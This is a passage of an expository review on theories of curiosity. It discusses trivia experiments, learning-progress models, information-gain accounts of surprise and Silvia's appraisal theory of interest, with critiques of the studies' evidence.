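People in this state are very curious, as Metcalfe and her colleagues had found in earlier work. Ten and colleagues conclude that conflict may be enough to produce curiosity but isn't necessary for it. Someone who favours the conflict formula can reply that wrong words with similar meanings often come to mind and get in the way, so there may still be some conflict. To settle this, researchers could compare people who report such a blocking word with people who report only a blank.

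The theories also predict that curiosity peaks at different levels of confidence. Atkinson's formula peaks when $P$, the chance that one's guess is right, is 50 per cent, as does the entropy of "right or wrong". Dubey and Griffiths credit Loewenstein with a different expression, $-c\log c$ for confidence $c$, which peaks at about 37 per cent. The region of proximal learning theory predicts a peak well above 50 per cent.

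### The trivia experiments

In the best-known experiment, from 2009, Kang and colleagues gave 40 trivia questions to 19 students in a brain scanner. One question asked which instrument its inventors had meant to sound like a human singing (the violin). The students guessed each answer silently, rated their curiosity from 1 to 7, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. Kang and colleagues rescaled the curiosity ratings so that 0 was each student's own average and 1 was one standard deviation above it. The best-fitting curve was

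$$\text{curiosity} = -0.49 - 0.39P + 4.77P(1-P)$$

The curve starts at −0.49 for a student with no confidence, rises to about 0.52 at 46 per cent confidence, and falls to −0.88 for a student who is certain. For three quarters of the students, the estimated peak was between 45 and 55 per cent. The correlation between curiosity and $P(1-P)$ was 0.44, so this measure of uncertainty accounted for about a fifth of the variation in curiosity. Much of the rest presumably depended on students' interest in musical instruments.

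The test was slightly biased against a late peak, so these results are weaker evidence against one than they seem. The fitted curve is a parabola, which is symmetric and so can't show a slow rise followed by a sudden drop. The students could also answer that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and the theories differ most about these cases, but so few students gave this answer that Kang and colleagues left it out.

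A further experiment tested whether the curiosity ratings predicted behaviour. Ten students got 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, so each answer they bought meant giving up another. Twenty others had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for an answer, without knowing how long it would take. The more curious students were more likely to spend a token or wait, and each additional standard deviation of curiosity was associated with 3.7 more seconds of waiting. In 2015 Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb found similar evidence when they tracked people's gaze as they read trivia questions. Curious readers looked sooner at the place where the answer was about to appear.

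Litman, Hutchins and Russon studied tip-of-the-tongue states in 2005. Their participants, too, were most curious when they had partial knowledge. They also measured two curious temperaments, one marked by enjoyment of new ideas and the other by discomfort at not knowing. Ten and colleagues report that enjoyment predicted curiosity about questions to which people had no answer, while discomfort predicted curiosity about words on the tip of the tongue. Neither reliably predicted the other kind of curiosity. If this is right, the curve of curiosity against knowledge covers two rather different states, and a single formula may not fit both.

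Metcalfe and colleagues went further by changing what people believed about their own answers. In one of their ten experiments, 80 students answered 128 general knowledge questions and rated their confidence, then learned whether they were right on half the questions. When they had answered correctly with middling confidence, learning this cut their curiosity from about 53 points out of 100 to about 9. Learning that they were wrong raised their curiosity by about 17 points when they had been 90 per cent confident, but made almost no difference when they had been 10 per cent confident.

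The region of proximal learning predicts the sudden jump in curiosity after confident mistakes, because these people had thought they knew the answer and now found themselves just short of knowing it. The lack of change among the guessers is hard to explain with a simple reading of the information gap. A trivia question already identifies the missing fact, and these students now had confirmation that they didn't know it. They could see the gap and were still only mildly curious. So at least for trivia, the low end of the curve must come mostly from not caring, or from having no sense of being close to the answer, rather than from failing to notice the gap.

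Other experiments in the series offered people an answer without saying whether it was true. A correct answer made people more curious about their confident mistakes, and a false one made them more curious about answers they had confidently got right. Berlyne's formula explains this because the offered answer competes with a strong answer already in mind. In the planet example, adding a rival of strength 0.6 to the astronomer's answer of 0.9 raises the formula's result from 0.04 to about 0.73. But a false answer did not make people more curious about their mistakes, though presumably it should have competed with those too.

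Dubey and Griffiths thought that how much people care about an answer depends on whether they expect to need it. On their theory, this expectation can make curiosity peak at middling confidence or remove that peak. They gave Kang and colleagues' 40 questions to 298 people online, who then chose which answers to reveal before a quiz with a small cash bonus. Each reveal took ten seconds. In the group that knew the quiz favoured questions they had been confident about, curiosity peaked at middling confidence. In the group that knew the quiz would pick questions at random, curiosity was highest where confidence was lowest. The bonus complicates the result, since revealing an answer to win eight cents isn't quite curiosity. Still, people who knew nothing about a question were willing to find out the answer when it was as likely to be useful as any other.

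### Showing people their gaps

Asking people to rate their confidence may itself make them notice a gap in their knowledge. Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, avoided this by testing people's knowledge and showing only some of them the result. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions on each of six subtopics of elephant conservation in Botswana, then chose whether to read or skip a chapter on each. Before each choice, one group saw a bar showing that they knew 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the subtopic. The control group saw only the chapter's title.

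The first experiment had 501 participants and the second had 511. As planned, Frede and colleagues excluded from the main analysis anyone who read every chapter or skipped every chapter. This removed more than half of the participants, leaving 235 in the first experiment and 229 in the second.

How much people knew affected what they read only when they could see it, and had no detectable effect in the control group. In the first experiment, the odds of reading the chapter were about three times the control group's for people who saw a score of 33 per cent, and about a quarter of the control group's for those who saw 100 per cent. This is good evidence that perceived gaps, not just real ones, affect what people choose to learn.

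The evidence for a peak is weaker. In the first experiment, people shown a score of 0 per cent were about as likely to read as those shown 33 per cent, so curiosity fell as knowledge increased but did not clearly rise first. The second experiment was the same except that people knew they would take the test again. Reading peaked at 33 per cent, and the odds of reading at 0 per cent were 0.4 times those at 33 per cent, although Frede and colleagues had expected the retest to make a score of 0 per cent especially motivating.

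Very few people scored zero: in the groups that saw their scores, the 0 per cent condition had only 33 decisions in the first experiment and 29 in the second. Guessing also makes low scores a poor measure of knowledge. With four options per question, someone who knows nothing has a 42 per cent chance of getting none of three questions right, and the same chance of getting one right. Many people at 33 per cent may therefore have known no more than those at zero. If so, the difference between them in the second experiment came partly from what the bar led them to believe. Frede and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may also cause bad feelings that make people withdraw. That would be a kind of aversion, but to failure rather than to novelty or complexity.

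### Is an unknown answer an intense stimulus?

In the trivia experiments, the horizontal axis is participants' reported confidence, not a property of the question. A violinist and someone who never listens to music might report different confidence about the same violin question. The curiosity peaks can support the two-system account only if a question becomes more intense as confidence falls, so that zero confidence lies at the far end of the Wundt curve, where aversion is strongest.

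This assumption has some merit, since novelty and the other collative variables also depend on the person. But the intensity depends on which kind of uncertainty is measured. A person with no idea of the answer faces many possible answers, so the entropy over answers is high, but the entropy over whether their own guess is right or wrong is zero, because they are certain it is wrong.

In another of Metcalfe and colleagues' experiments, after answering 64 questions, 42 people rated how surprised they would be to learn that each answer was wrong, and 56 others rated their curiosity. As confidence rose, people's expectation of being wrong fell in nearly a straight line, while curiosity followed an inverted U. Whether curiosity falls at high intensity therefore depends on how intensity is defined. It falls if intensity means the expectation of being wrong, but not if it means the entropy of "right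 or wrong", in which case there is no fall for an aversion system to explain.

Even on the first reading, aversion seems an unlikely explanation for most trivia. "In what year did Luxembourg introduce postcodes?" is short and easy to understand. Hardly anyone knows the answer and few people want it, but the question seems unlikely to overwhelm them. The rating scales can't settle the matter because they start at no curiosity, so someone who is indifferent to a question and someone who would pay to avoid the answer would both choose the lowest rating.

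Curiosity about a conjuring trick is harder to explain with the knowledge account. A spectator who has no idea how a coin vanished should be in the same position as the novice with four faint guesses, but badly wants to know. A fair reply is that the spectator knows a great deal about coins, and so strongly expects the coin to still be in the conjuror's hand, which clashes with the sight of the empty hand. But then a confidence rating is a poor measure of the knowledge that matters, because the spectator may have zero confidence in any explanation of the trick, just as with the postcodes.

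A better test would vary the complexity of the question and the person's knowledge of the subject separately. If intensity causes the fall in curiosity, very complex questions should put off even people who know the subject well. If ignorance causes it, simple questions on an unfamiliar subject should be about as dull as complex ones.

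## The learning account: the peak as a by-product

The knowledge account describes which gaps in knowledge make people curious, but mostly leaves unexplained why they care about those gaps. The learning account starts from the purpose of curiosity. Time is limited, so a sensible learner spends it where it adds most to what they know. A student with a few hundred words of Portuguese learns more in an hour from a children's book than from the alphabet or a difficult novel, and if curiosity steers people towards learning, the children's book should attract the student most. On this view, middling difficulty attracts people most only when it teaches them most, so the peak should move or disappear when something else teaches more.

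### Which knowledge is worth having

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* (2020), give this idea a precise form. They describe a learner who will meet some things again and earns a reward for responding to each of them correctly. The value of the learner's knowledge is

$$V=\sum_k p_k c_k$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that the next thing will be $k$, and $c_k$ is the learner's confidence, meaning the probability of getting $k$ right. $V$ is therefore the chance of responding correctly to whatever comes next. If nine in ten buses at a stop are number 12s and the rest are number 40s, ten more percentage points of confidence about the 12's route add 0.09 to $V$, while ten more about the 40's route add only 0.01.

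Confidence grows with the number of past encounters, $h$:

$$c=1-e^{-ah}$$

Here $a$ sets how fast the thing is to learn. With $a=0.5$, confidence is 39 per cent after one encounter, 63 per cent after two and 78 per cent after three, so each encounter teaches less than the one before. The benefit of a little more exposure is the slope of $V$:

$$\frac{dV}{dh}=p\,a\,e^{-ah}=p\,a\,(1-c)$$

Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity about something roughly tracks this slope. Whether there is a peak depends on $p$. If everything is equally likely to turn up again and equally fast to learn, curiosity is proportional to $1-c$, so it is highest for whatever the learner knows least about and falls steadily as $c$ increases.

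The peak appears if things that turned up often in the past are more likely to turn up in future. Suppose $p$ is proportional to $h$. Since $ah=-\ln(1-c)$, curiosity is then proportional to

$$-(1-c)\ln(1-c)$$

This value is about 0.09 at 10 per cent confidence, peaks at 0.37 at 63 per cent, and falls to 0.23 at 90 per cent. The learner neglects rare things because they will probably not come up again, and common things because there is little left to learn about them. In Dubey and Griffiths's example, someone in San Francisco has no reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, until they accept a job there.

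The position of the peak depends on how closely the future follows the past. If $p$ grows as $h^n$, the peak is at $c=1-e^{-n}$, which is 63 per cent for $n=1$, 39 per cent for $n=0.5$ and zero for $n=0$. Kang and colleagues' peak at 46 per cent would need an $n$ of about 0.62. Nobody knows what $n$ is for trivia, so the theory can fit almost any peak after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to set $p$ before they measure the peak.

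Dubey and Griffiths objected that an information gap can't make anyone curious about something wholly unfamiliar, but their own formula has the same problem when $p$ is proportional to $h$, because curiosity is then zero at zero confidence. They could reply that infants have too short a past to expect the future to repeat it, so infants should be most curious about novel things.

### Changing what people will need

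The trivia experiment with a bonus quiz did set $p$ in advance. In the 2020 version, 303 people rated their confidence and curiosity before they heard about the quiz. In both groups, these curiosity ratings peaked at moderate confidence.

After participants learned how the quiz would pick its questions, only the group whose quiz favoured high-confidence questions kept the peak. Their fitted chance of revealing an answer was highest at about 48 per cent confidence, roughly 14 percentage points above its level at zero confidence. In the group whose quiz picked questions at random, the fitted chance fell by about 27 percentage points from zero to full confidence.

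These results are close to what the theory predicts. People usually learn a trivia answer after seeing it once, so the value of revealing it is $p(1-c)$, where $p$ is the probability that the question appears in the quiz and $c$ is confidence. If questions appear in proportion to confidence, the value is proportional to $c(1-c)$, which peaks at 50 per cent confidence.

However, some people in the random-quiz group apparently departed from the theory and still preferred questions they were moderately confident about. Dubey and Griffiths also sorted individuals by whether they revealed more answers at low, middling or high confidence. In this group, a steady fall in revealed answers from low to high confidence was more common than chance would produce, but so were two of the four patterns that count as an inverted U.

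The first set of ratings is closer to everyday curiosity, because nobody had mentioned money for correct answers. The theory can explain the peak in these ratings only if people treat unfamiliar trivia as unlikely to come up again. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

A second experiment varied how hard things were to learn. When everything has been encountered $h$ times, $a\,e^{-ah}$ is largest for things with learning speed $a=1/h$, so these are the most rewarding to explore. That speed is 0.5 after two encounters and 0.1 after ten. Learners should therefore start with what is easy and move on to harder things, whether or not the future resembles the past.

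The 209 participants had to unlock boxes by finding the right sequence of arrow keys. Each of the three games had two boxes. Each box took one key press to open in the easy game, three in the medium game and six in the hard game. After a few guesses at each game, participants had 30 practice guesses to divide among the games as they liked. They then got 12 guesses at one of the games and won 25 cents if they opened both of its boxes.

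| Condition | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four guesses at each game first; final game random | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
| Eight guesses at each game first; final game random | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Four guesses at each game first; hard game 80 per cent likely | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The numbers are average practice guesses. The medium game had the highest average only in the first condition. People practised the hard game more when they had more experience or were more likely to need it. In all three conditions, they tended to start with the easy game and move on to harder ones.

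The prize alone could explain much of this. Nobody needed to practise the easy game, because 12 guesses were enough to try every arrow on both boxes. The hard game required exactly 12 correct presses, so only someone who knew both sequences perfectly could win it. Because all three games were equally likely, the medium game was the obvious one to practise, even for someone with no curiosity.

Dubey and Griffiths accept this mixture to some extent, since they count information-seeking as curiosity whether or not a reward lies behind it. They also discuss curiosity that seems useless, such as wanting to know who committed the murder in a television drama. Their explanation is that identifying a murderer among one's acquaintances would be very valuable, and the drama imitates that situation, much as a doughnut appeals to an appetite that once helped people find scarce nutrients. That may well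 be right, but useless interests can't be evidence against the theory if any of them can be treated as a mistake about $p$.

### Slow starts

Son and Sethi (2006), in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, obtain a peak without any link between past and future. They ask how a student should divide limited time among several topics to get the highest total score, which is the sum of competence $b$ in each topic, weighted by the topic's importance. If every topic's learning curve rises fast and then flattens, like the one above, the least-known topics deserve the most time.

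Some skills start slowly, though. People learning to juggle may drop everything for days, then improve quickly, then spend months removing the last few errors. An S-shaped curve describes this:

$$b=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r(t-m)}} \qquad \frac{db}{dt}=r\,b(1-b)$$

Here $t$ is practice time, $m$ is the time at which competence reaches one half, and $r$ sets the speed. When $r=1$, the rate of learning is 0.09 at a competence of 10 per cent, 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent. The expression $b(1-b)$ has the same form as Atkinson's formula for the attraction of a goal.

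The two conditions for a peak can also occur together:

| Learning curve | Chance of needing it again | Where learning is worth most |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, then slow | Same for everything | At the lowest confidence |
| Fast, then slow | Proportional to past exposure | At 63 per cent |
| S-shaped | Same for everything | At 50 per cent |
| S-shaped | Proportional to past exposure | Somewhat above 50 per cent |

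Choosing the fastest-improving topic isn't always the best plan. Suppose a student is at 5 per cent on one skill and 80 per cent on another, with $r=1$ per hour. The second skill improves more than three times as fast at first. An hour of practice adds about 12 points to the second skill, but only 7 or 8 to the first. Six hours, however, would take the first skill from 5 to about 96 per cent, while the second can gain at most 20 points. Son and Sethi found that with S-shaped curves, the best division of time depends in complicated ways on how much time is available. So even a rational student would sometimes accept the slow start and skip the material in the middle.

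Dubey and Griffiths object that the shape of the curve can't explain why people practised the hard game more when they were likely to need it. But Son and Sethi's importance weights could explain this just as $p$ does. Ten and colleagues conclude in their 2025 review that the two models don't disagree. Dubey and Griffiths explored a condition that Son and Sethi left out, and vice versa.

### Following one's own progress

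These formulas assume a known learning curve, but people rarely know theirs in advance. According to the learning-progress hypothesis, they can get round this by continuing with whatever they have recently been getting better at. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a machine could reward itself for such improvement. In 2007 Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer suggested that human brains do something similar.

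Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, give two reasons for preferring learning progress to Berlyne's intermediate novelty. First, "intermediate" has no clear meaning without a scale, and the choice of scale is fairly arbitrary. Second, a moderately novel thing may teach nothing. They compare three things an infant might try to predict. Walls stay put, so there is nothing to learn. The infant also can't learn to predict the colour of the next car to pass the window, however long it watches. The movement of its own hand is hard to predict at first but gets easier, so the infant should spend its time on that.

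Someone predicting coin tosses will be right about half the time, however long they continue. A rule that favours middling success would keep them guessing forever, but a rule that favours progress would not, because their predictions never improve. This is why designers worried about the noisy-TV problem took an interest in learning progress.

On the usual view, novelty or complexity causes curiosity, which then improves learning. Oudeyer and colleagues add that learning is also rewarding in itself and makes the learner more curious about the activity being learned. The learner concentrates on one activity until progress slows, then moves to another that may have become learnable only because of the first. These choices produce the preference for middling difficulty, without the learner ever computing whether an activity is of that difficulty.

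Progress is hard to measure because, as Ten and colleagues point out, it means comparing two noisy scores. Comparing short stretches of practice makes the estimate unreliable, while comparing long ones makes it slow. If a person guesses at random for 15 trials, the success rate in the last eight will typically differ from that in the first seven by about 26 percentage points through luck alone, which can easily look like progress.

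### Do people follow their progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis online with 382 adults. Participants saw four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature decided the answer. The second added an irrelevant feature, and the third required people to combine two features. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn it. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants chose which family to play on each of 250 more trials. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no goal.

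| Family | Share of trials, told to learn | Share of trials, no goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature, one distraction | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features combined | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Neither group liked the families of intermediate difficulty best. People preparing for a test spent over a third of their time on the one family where there was nothing to learn, presumably because they were still getting it wrong and thought they should try harder. People without a goal tended to choose the easiest family. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues describe their results as extending the preference for intermediate complexity to learning activities, but these averages don't show that preference.

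The evidence for learning progress comes from a statistical model of individual choices. It gives each family a utility:

$$U=w_{PC}\,PC+w_{LP}\,LP$$

$PC$ is the person's success rate over the last 15 trials with that family, and $LP$ is the change in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those trials. The weights describe how strongly each quantity attracts that person. After a penalty for its extra weight, the model with both quantities still fitted better than the models with only one for 71 per cent of the people with a goal and 74 per cent of those without.

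This is good evidence that progress affects what people choose, but weaker evidence that they seek it. The average normalised weight on progress was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of over 0.6 in both. Many people must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave a family as they got better at it. This may be reasonable, since someone who has just worked out a rule may have no reason to stay.

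Ten, Kaushik and colleagues found that people who followed progress learned more than people whose choices depended mainly on a preference for low success rates. Of the progress-followers, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, against 35 per cent of the others, who spent more time on the random one. Following progress may have caused the difference, but quick learners improve at whatever they practise, so the model may classify them as progress-followers because they learn well.

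The same data contain another inverted U, which relates difficulty to learning rather than to curiosity. People who tended to choose families of middling difficulty, judged by their own recent scores, performed best at the end, and those who chose the easiest or hardest did worse. This supports the learning account's claim that middling material can teach most. The data gave much less support to its other claim, that people are drawn to such material for that reason.

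Later experiments found a more consistent attraction to learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let adults move freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. The adults stayed longer where they were making more progress, and when they left, they favoured places that looked new and where they could expect to make progress. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results for 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. The children who cared more about progress also learned better. Novelty mattered in both experiments, which makes sense because people have no record of progress at something they have never tried.

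Researchers still disagree about how to calculate progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that learners should measure progress by the size of a change in performance, regardless of its direction. A cook whose cakes start burning in a new oven is getting worse but has something to learn. If only improvement were rewarded, the cook would switch to another activity.

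Progress is also a rate, so an answer that takes twice as long to obtain should arouse about half as much curiosity. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expected effort did not affect curiosity, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. A less strict version might survive, in which curiosity depends only on how much a person expects to learn, and they weigh the effort separately when deciding whether to seek the answer.

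### One purpose and several mechanisms

Ten and colleagues bring these theories together with those in the knowledge account. They distinguish explanations of what curiosity achieves from explanations of how it works. Both kinds of explanation can be true at once. For example, a car's thermostat keeps the engine from overheating, and it may do so with wax that expands when hot.

In their synthesis, the purpose of curiosity is to increase knowledge as much as possible in limited time. Dubey and Griffiths, Son and Sethi, and the learning-progress theorists all start from this purpose but weight pieces of knowledge differently. Berlyne's conflict, Loewenstein's information gap, Metcalfe's feeling of almost knowing and Atkinson's chance of success are possible mechanisms for achieving that purpose. Each gives an easily obtained clue that there is something to learn and that the person knows enough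 to learn it. Having two strong rival answers, for instance, suggests that a person is close to understanding but has not yet understood.

Ten and colleagues therefore call the inverted U an "epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product with no causal role of its own. They don't expect it everywhere. If learning curves rise fast from the start and everything is equally likely to be useful, a preference for middling confidence would be a mistake. Even with S-shaped curves, the best choice depends on what else is available.

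The synthesis explains why the peak appears under some conditions and not others better than the two-system account does. Telling people that a quiz would pick questions at random removed the peak. Telling them this changed neither the questions nor their complexity, so it shouldn't have affected when an aversion system becomes active.

The claim that all four mechanisms approximate the best way to learn is more speculative, as Ten and colleagues acknowledge. Different questions should make someone most curious under different mechanisms, so the mechanisms can't all be equally good guides to learning. Researchers could find out which is best by measuring how much people learn from questions at each level of conflict, familiarity and expected success.

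The learning account's description of curiosity's purpose is also incomplete, because all the formulas assume a fixed list of things to learn. Curious people often find things that weren't on any list. Someone who comes across origami for the first time has one more subject they know nothing about, and none of the formulas gives that discovery a value.

Ten and colleagues also mention evidence that people get bored with tasks that are too hard, as well as with tasks that are too easy. If so, the far end of the curve can be unpleasant on the learning account too. The unpleasantness would come from failing to learn, and its function would be to make people switch to something they can learn.

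### Surprises too big to believe

In *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, Yanagisawa and Honda (2025) try to derive the Wundt curve from learning. Their horizontal axis is surprise, defined as $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability of an observation $o$ under a person's beliefs. The measure builds on *Free-Energy Model of Emotion Potential* (Yanagisawa, 2021), which showed that surprise splits into a part for novelty and a part for uncertainty. Both parts have the same unit, which offers an answer to the old problem of how to add different collative variables together.

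The vertical axis is information gain, or how much the observation changes the person's beliefs. Suppose someone expects it to be 15 degrees outside, give or take about 3, and looks at a thermometer that is accurate to about 1 degree. If it reads 20, their estimate will move close to 20. If the expectation and the thermometer's errors both follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, the gain grows with the square of the prediction error $\delta$, the gap between expectation and reading. The gain has no upper limit, so a reading of 90 degrees would produce a much larger gain than a reading of 20.

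Yanagisawa and Honda get the gain to fall by adding a small constant, $\varepsilon=0.001$, to the probability of every reading. In effect, the person now allows for a slight chance that the reading has nothing to do with the temperature. Their new belief is a mixture of the belief they would have if they trusted the reading and the belief they already had. The old belief has the weight

$$w_{old}=\frac{\varepsilon}{e(\delta)+\varepsilon} \qquad e(\delta)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_l^2)}\right)$$

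where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the expectation and $\sigma_l^2$ that of the thermometer's errors. With their example values of 10 and 1, the results are approximately as follows. The gain is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.

| Prediction error (degrees) | Weight of old belief | Gain without the constant | Gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
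| 10 | 9% | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 97% | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 17.3 | 0.0 |

At 10 degrees off, the person mostly trusts the thermometer and learns a lot, but at 15 degrees off they decide it must be broken and learn almost nothing. The whole fall in learning comes from the added constant. Any positive value produces it, and the exact value has little effect on where it occurs. The old and new beliefs have equal weight at an error of about 12.3 degrees when the constant is 0.001, and at about 17.4 degrees when it is a thousand times smaller.

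The calculation in the table covers what the person can expect to learn by updating their beliefs. Yanagisawa and Honda also calculate a second gain, from recognising what caused the observation, which peaks at a lower level of surprise. They link the first gain to diversive curiosity and the second to specific curiosity, and suggest that good inquiry alternates between them. They also find that people with vaguer expectations can keep learning from larger errors, which they take as an argument for an open mind. This finding would also mean that novices' curiosity peaks at larger errors than experts'.

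Yanagisawa and Honda justify the constant by the fact that neurons fire occasionally even without a stimulus. They also argue that unlimited gain is unrealistic because people have limited mental resources, but the constant represents only the spontaneous firing. The person in the model doubts a reading of 90 degrees rather than being overwhelmed by it. Yanagisawa and Honda acknowledge that they left out individual capacity, and that surprise beyond it may cause negative emotions.

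The model also reproduces only part of the Wundt curve. Information gain can fall to zero but not below it, so an enormous surprise should leave people indifferent rather than repelled. Yanagisawa and other colleagues had earlier modelled the curve by adding S-shaped reward and aversion functions, which can produce a negative tail. Replacing those functions with information gain removes both the aversion system and the negative tail.

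Even indifference seems to be the wrong prediction for some very large surprises. Under this model, someone who watches a coin vanish in a magic trick should dismiss what they saw, but most people ask to see the trick again.

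## The appraisal account: new, but within one's grasp

The vanished coin is less of a problem for the appraisal account. The spectator has seen something new and assumes the conjuror used a method they would understand if they saw the trick from behind. The psychologist Paul Silvia holds that interest requires judging both that something is new and that one can make sense of it. He calls the second judgement "coping potential". People who find something new but think they can't understand it feel confused rather than interested.

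An appraisal is a judgement of what something means for oneself, usually made automatically and sometimes without noticing. Appraisal theorists hold that each emotion comes from its own combination of appraisals. Noba's *Knowledge Emotions*, a teaching text, gives their basic argument that if events caused emotions directly, everyone would feel the same about the same event. But a snake on the driveway may terrify the postman and delight a zoologist. The collative variables also depend on the observer, but Silvia adds a judgement people make about themselves.

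In Berlyne's model, a stimulus raises arousal, and the size of the rise determines how pleasant the stimulus is. Appraisal theories reverse part of this order. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) describes emotions as starting with appraisals, which then produce the bodily reaction (such as a change in heart rate or wider pupils), the feeling and the urge to act. Arousal is then a result of interest, not a cause of it. Researchers testing Silvia's theory therefore don't have to settle which measure of arousal belongs on the horizontal axis, but they do have to measure people's judgements, in practice by asking them.

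### When interest should peak

The theory has no curve built into it. Whether one appears depends on how quickly understanding fails as things get more complex. Silvia did not put the theory in the following form, and the numbers are invented, but they show what it predicts. Let $x$ be complexity from 0 to 1, and let interest be complexity multiplied by coping potential:

$$I(x)=x\,c(x) \qquad c(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{10(x-a)}}$$

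Here $a$ is the person's ability, meaning the complexity at which coping potential drops to one half. The formula multiplies the two judgements, so something very complex arouses no interest in a person who can't follow it at all.

| Ability | Interest at $x=0.2$ | At $x=0.5$ | At $x=0.9$ | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.10 at $x=0.20$ |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.45 at $x=0.55$ |
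| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | None: rises throughout |

As complexity increases, beginners lose interest early, experts stay interested, and people in between show the inverted U. Anything that helps people understand should move the peak to the right. For example, a family tree at the front of a long Russian novel doesn't make the plot any less complicated, but it should keep more readers interested to the end.

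In this model, interest can fall to zero but not below it. Beyond that point people are confused, but confusion need not drive them away. *Interest and Confusion* (Audrin and Coppin, 2022) quotes Silvia's description of confusion as a signal that one doesn't understand and should do something differently, which can mean trying harder or giving up.

### Ratings, a clue and expertise

The University of Glasgow's *Art Seeking Understanding*, an annotated bibliography of research on the psychology of art, summarises Silvia's main experiments. In one from 2010, 61 students looked at 14 works of experimental visual art and rated how interesting, how confusing, how new and complex, and how easy to understand each one was. In 2013, Silvia reported a similar study in which 174 people rated 11 images, mostly abstract works that mixed letters, words and pictures. Each number below is roughly how much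 the rating of interest or confusion changes when the judgement on the left goes up by one point.

| Judgement | Interest | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| New and complex (2010) | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Understandable (2010) | 0.40 | −0.47 |
| New and complex (2013) | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Understandable (2013) | 0.55 | −0.36 |

Novelty and complexity went with more of both emotions, while understanding went with more interest and less confusion, as the theory predicts.

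In these figures the two judgements are added, not multiplied, so the condition for a fall in interest is slightly different. With the 2010 figures, an extra point of complexity adds 0.45 to interest, and each point of understanding lost subtracts 0.40. Interest therefore falls only where an extra point of complexity lowers understanding by more than about 1.1 points. With the 2013 figures, the threshold is about 0.6 points. For an inverted U, understanding has to drop slowly at first and then steeply as complexity rises, as it does when a reader follows a long argument fairly well and then can no longer follow it.

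Ratings like these can't show what causes what. People who enjoy a picture may well say they understood it because they enjoyed it. A second experiment from 2010 addressed this by changing how much people understood. Fifty students read two abstract poems from a work called *The Life of Haifisch*, and half of them, presumably chosen at random, received a clue to the meaning of the second poem.

The students with the clue found the second poem more interesting than the first (a coefficient of 1.18) and much less confusing (−2.68).

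Both groups read the same words, so a theory in which the response depends only on the poem can't explain the difference. But besides helping people follow the poem, a clue tells them its subject, and an exciting subject could itself add interest. A useful control would be an equally exciting clue that didn't help people follow the poem.

The experiment also measured interest, which may not be the same as curiosity. Erdemli and colleagues use "curiosity" for wanting knowledge and "interest" for the enjoyment and engagement people feel once they have it. A clue tells readers part of what a poem is about, so it could make them more interested in the poem but less curious about its meaning.

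Expertise had effects similar to the clue's, but weaker. According to the University of Glasgow bibliography, people in the 2013 study who knew more about art found the same images more interesting (0.15) and less confusing (−0.13). Their interest also depended more on novelty and complexity, and less on understanding. If the figures in the table describe someone of average expertise, then the weights on interest for a person one unit above average are about 0.40 for novelty and complexity and 0.45 for understanding. For a person one unit below, they are 0.24 and 0.65. An extra point of complexity would therefore lower the more expert person's interest only if it reduced their understanding by more than about 0.9 points, compared with about 0.4 for the less expert person. This is the shift in the peak that the theory predicts. But the study did not assign people to levels of expertise, and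 those who find strange art interesting are presumably more likely to learn about it.

### Does understanding just lower the intensity?

The two-system account can still explain the poem experiment well. A clue makes a poem less uncertain, and it may also make it less complex by helping readers see several lines as a unit. The clue therefore changes the stimulus as Berlyne defined it, even though the words stay the same. It lowers the poem's arousal potential and moves the poem left along the Wundt curve, which makes a difficult poem more pleasant.

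Silvia's rating studies give some reason to doubt this reply. If understanding affects interest only by lowering intensity, then to the left of the peak novelty should raise interest and understanding should lower it, and to the right these effects should reverse. In both studies, novelty and understanding each went with more interest, which is hard to explain with a single curve relating interest to intensity. This evidence is again weakened by the possibility that people may claim to understand the things they like.

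A better test would give readers clues to simple poems as well as difficult ones. On the two-system account, a clue to a simple poem should make it duller, because the poem is already to the left of the peak. On the appraisal account, the clue should do this only if it also makes the poem seem less new or complex. Researchers would therefore need readers to rate each poem's novelty and complexity before and after the clue.

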